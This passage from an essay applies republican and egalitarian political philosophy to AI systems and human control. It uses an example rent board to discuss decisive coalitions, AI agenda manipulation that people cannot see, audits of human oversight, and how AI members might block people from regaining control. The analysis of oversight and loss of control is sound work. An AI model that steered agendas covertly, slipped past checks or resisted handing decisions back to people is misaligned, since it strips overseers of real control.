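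A generous income and an excellent AI agent could supply most of what Ana needs as a human being, but much less of what she needs in the other two roles. Anderson sees the economy as a joint product, in which even a basketball star depends on whoever sweeps the court. She argues that people who rely on miners' work can't abandon an injured miner on the grounds that he chose the job. If machines did nearly all the work, fewer people could make claims on others based on the work they contribute. Firms' decisions would still affect them, but they would have to claim influence over those firms as citizens.

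Anderson also thinks that people can't sign away their fundamental freedoms, and her reason bears on the dispute between Begon and Nussbaum about giving up control permanently. She argues that other people have a duty to treat the signer as an equal, which the signer's consent can't cancel, rather than that the contract would be bad for the signer. On this view, a company would have to refuse an irrevocable transfer of Ana's basic freedoms, without anyone needing to judge whether her wish was foolish.

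### Depending on a kind master

Pettit's account of domination explains why it matters that Ana can take her affairs back, even if the company treats her well. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) compares a person's options to doors. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that a choice is free only if every door is open, including those the person doesn't want to use. Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could close one at will. A slave with a kind master may do as he pleases all his life, but only because the master lets him. Pettit sees a modern parallel in an employee whose boss can legally fire her at any time.

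The company behind Ana's agent is a doorkeeper in this sense if it can raise her fees, change what the agent recommends or close her account without having to answer to her. Even if its managers are kind, she depends on them staying kind and on any future owner being kind too.

Being able to switch to a competitor would help, but not if all competitors offered much the same terms. Pettit therefore wants laws that protect people in weak positions and let them protect themselves, for example by forming unions or suing as a group. A state strong enough to enforce such laws could dominate people too, so citizens need to share control over it through elections, courts, independent media and protest. A government passes Pettit's "tough-luck test" if people who dislike one of its laws can regard the law as bad luck, rather than the work of a will that is hostile or indifferent to them. An AI government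 that made wise laws but answered to nobody would fail the test.

Some philosophers doubt that software can dominate anyone. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, reports an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that algorithms have no will of their own and can even reduce domination by leaving officials less room for whim. Sparks and Jayaram add that if a bank uses an algorithm to decide on loans, customers must be able to challenge it, or it may pass on the will of its makers. Their argument also works better for a loan formula than for an agent that makes plans and pursues goals. Hamilton is mainly concerned with the owners, who have a will in either case.

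Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies Pettit's theory to an AI system far more intelligent than people and devoted to their welfare. He compares people living under it to the pets of a kind owner. They would be free only if they could contest its decisions and stop it when its reasons failed to convince them, but he expects the system could defeat any check they devised. For them to be free, it would have to be unable to harm them, even if it never wanted to. Sparrow doubts anyone could arrange this, so he sees a strong reason to halt research that might produce such a system.

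Sparrow is right that making a system kind doesn't make it accountable. But his standard is hard to meet, because any group of neighbours could overpower one of its members if the rest wanted to. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, describes domination as a matter of degree, and in his earlier account it depends on how easily and safely the stronger party can interfere. Developers and governments can therefore reduce domination without eliminating it, by dividing control among separately owned systems, ensuring that people can shut them down, and making interference harder and riskier.

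### Who can settle a decision?

Tracking such changes requires measuring how much of a decision people still control. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report from the research organisation RAND, use social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a matter whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it being decisive. *Impossibility in Belief Merging* (2016) calls a decisive coalition with a single member a dictator.

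Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how many members the minimal ones need, and who those members are. They also identify three ways people could lose control. Organisations may remove people from decisions, give AI systems some of the power to decide, or let AI systems choose which options people see.

Suppose a five-member board sets rent limits in Ana's city by majority vote. Any three members can decide a matter, so there are ten minimal coalitions. The table shows what happens to these coalitions as the city replaces the members with AI systems one at a time.

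| AI members | All human | Mixed | All AI | Coalitions that need a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The third replacement matters most. Before it, the human members can pass a measure without any AI vote, and the AI members cannot pass one by themselves. After it, the reverse is true. An average would not show this change, because the human share of places in the coalitions falls by the same 20 percentage points at every step. Even the last column drops only from ten to nine. Anyone monitoring the board should watch for the first coalition that can pass a measure without a human member.

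The coalitions have three members throughout, but measuring their size would reveal a different change. If the city cut the board to one person because AI staff now did most of the work, the minimal coalition would shrink from three members to one, even though that member was human.

Moon and Boudreaux also define an end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Whether the board reaches it depends on whether the AI members vote independently. If three of them ran on the same model and always voted alike, they could settle everything, and the board would reach the end state with two people still on it. A board of five independent AI members would never reach it, because they would form ten minimal coalitions, even though no human had a vote. Five people who required unanimity would have only one minimal coalition and would fit the definition without any AI.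 The number of coalitions is therefore little guide to human control unless one also knows who is in them and who votes together.

### Choosing the options

All five seats can stay human while an AI system decides the result. Suppose the members must spend a budget on repairing old flats, building new ones or subsidising rents. Their preferences are as follows:

- Two members prefer repairs, then building, then subsidies.
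- Two prefer building, then subsidies, then repairs.
- One prefers subsidies, then repairs, then building.

A majority of the board prefers repairs to building, a majority prefers building to subsidies, and a majority prefers subsidies to repairs. If the board votes on two plans and then votes between the winner and the third, the third always wins, as long as members vote for what they prefer. An AI system that prepares the agenda can therefore get any of the three plans by scheduling it last, even though the system has no vote and all ten minimal coalitions are still entirely human.

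An AI system could also leave a plan off the agenda. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three mechanisms because people would not know about the options they never saw. Counting votes can't reveal this, so an auditor would have to compare the options on the agenda with those that residents, staff or a rival system had suggested.

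### Would a required human decide anything?

Moon and Boudreaux want policymakers to consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions in high-stakes settings such as democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure. On the rent board, a limit of two AI members would put at least one human in every such coalition. The city could instead allow four AI members but require one human vote for any decision. The only human member could then block any measure, but would need two AI votes to pass one. A veto protects people from changes they dislike, but a minimum should also cover the power to propose and pass measures so that people can change the law.

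One objection to requiring human approval is that the human will approve whatever the machine proposes. The World Economic Forum (2026) describes company boards as voting, "often blindly", on where human judgement ends and machine authority begins. It gives the example of a purchasing agent that bargains so successfully that an essential supplier collapses. A manager could have approved each contract without noticing that together they would ruin the supplier. Tech Policy Press' *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* makes a related criticism of the EU's AI Act, which requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems but doesn't specify at what level. A firm might have people check individual transactions without anyone reviewing the overall strategy.

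Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. These measures are useful, but a low override rate is ambiguous because people have less reason to object to a system that is usually right. Pettit's doorkeeper has control even when every door is open. Similarly, a board member who rarely objects may still control the system, provided she would notice a bad proposal and could stop it.

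An auditor could test this by planting flawed proposals among the real ones and withdrawing the flawed ones before anyone acted on them. Two members might each approve 98 of 100 ordinary proposals. If one catches 18 of 20 planted flaws and the other catches two, only the first is exercising much oversight.

Boudreaux writes down his own ideas before he asks a model anything, because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him. Board members could likewise agree on their aims and list some options before they see the AI's proposals, and could have another provider's system criticise those proposals. If the technical work were beyond any human even with this help, people could still decide what it was for and which risks to accept.

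These safeguards take time, so competition will make it hard for a firm to keep them unless a law also binds its rivals. Passing such a law requires working collective power, so people need to have some already in order to protect the rest.

### Could people take decisions back?

A loss of influence is much worse if it is permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats whether people have lost influence and whether they can regain it as separate questions, because people may have little influence now and still have a realistic way to recover it. In RAND's interview, Boudreaux gives three reasons why recovery might fail. AI systems in control would have to agree to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing the systems from every institution that relied on them would be complicated and expensive.

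Whether people can regain a majority on the rent board depends on who appoints its members. If the board fills its own vacancies by majority vote, three AI members can keep people out indefinitely. If the city council appoints and dismisses members, it can restore a human majority at its next meeting. An auditor would then have to ask the same question about the council, and continue until she reached a body that people could still control.

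Lost skills are harder to restore by vote. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative describes a model in which accurate AI advice gives people less reason to learn. Their learning also maintains a shared stock of knowledge, so each person who relies on AI benefits while the community slowly loses knowledge. In the model, moderately accurate AI can leave people better off overall, but very accurate AI does more harm than good, and shared knowledge can fall past a tipping point. This result is theoretical, and the size of the effect in any real profession is unknown.

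Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could return decisions to people, and that they keep the expertise, institutional knowledge and procedures for doing so. The rent board could hold a yearly exercise in which people made several real decisions without AI members or AI-written papers. Inspectors would record how long the decisions took, how good they were, and whether the courts and the council's own computer systems could carry them out.

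A group can maintain its skills more easily than one person can in one important respect. Ana can refuse to practise reading accounts without endangering the city, as long as enough other people can read them. The city could pay volunteers to stay in practice, so it wouldn't have to force anyone. It would need to recruit them from different parts of society, or only a small class of experts would be able to take back control.

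### Is a vote enough?

Formal inclusion can matter, though disabled people's long exclusion from voting and public office might seem to show that it achieves little. Many countries have denied the vote to people whom a court judged mentally incapable. Better ramps or clearer ballots would not have helped these people vote, because they lacked the formal right.

People can have formal rights and still have very little influence. Anderson argues that a group excluded from shops, transport or workplaces has second-class citizenship even if its members have all their political rights. She notes that disabled people have sought changes to public spaces and jobs, which giving them money could not replace. A voter may be unable to climb the steps to the polling station, and a deaf councillor may have no interpreter at the meeting where her colleagues settle the budget.

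Moon and Boudreaux's metrics would not detect this kind of exclusion. Suppose a blind woman on the rent board receives her papers only as scanned images that her screen reader can't process. Like every other member, she has a full vote and belongs to six of the ten minimal coalitions, but she has to rely on whoever summarises the papers for her. If AI systems began producing proposals too long and technical for any human to follow, her colleagues would need what she already needs, which is information in a form they can use, enough time, and help from someone they have chosen.

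Theories of equal citizenship also exclude some people. Pettit says a free society gives free status to its "adult, able-minded" permanent residents, and Anderson attributes equal moral agency to "all competent adults". Course notes from Pomona College raise the question of what Anderson's standard offers people who could not live as social equals even with good care, and suggest that society might help them for humanitarian reasons instead. Kittay's daughter Sesha would then depend on other people's compassion, while others could claim help as equals.

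Pettit's idea of domination can be more useful for protecting Sesha than his definition of citizenship. She is at the mercy of the people who run her home whether or not she can vote, and having a surrogate vote for her would do little to change that. Their power is limited because other people can inspect the home, complain and go to court for her. Those protections have to exist before any one family needs them. Disabled children gained a right to schooling from a court, in *Mills v. Board of Education*, and then from Congress. A brilliant adviser might have persuaded one school to admit one child, but could not have negotiated that right for all of them.
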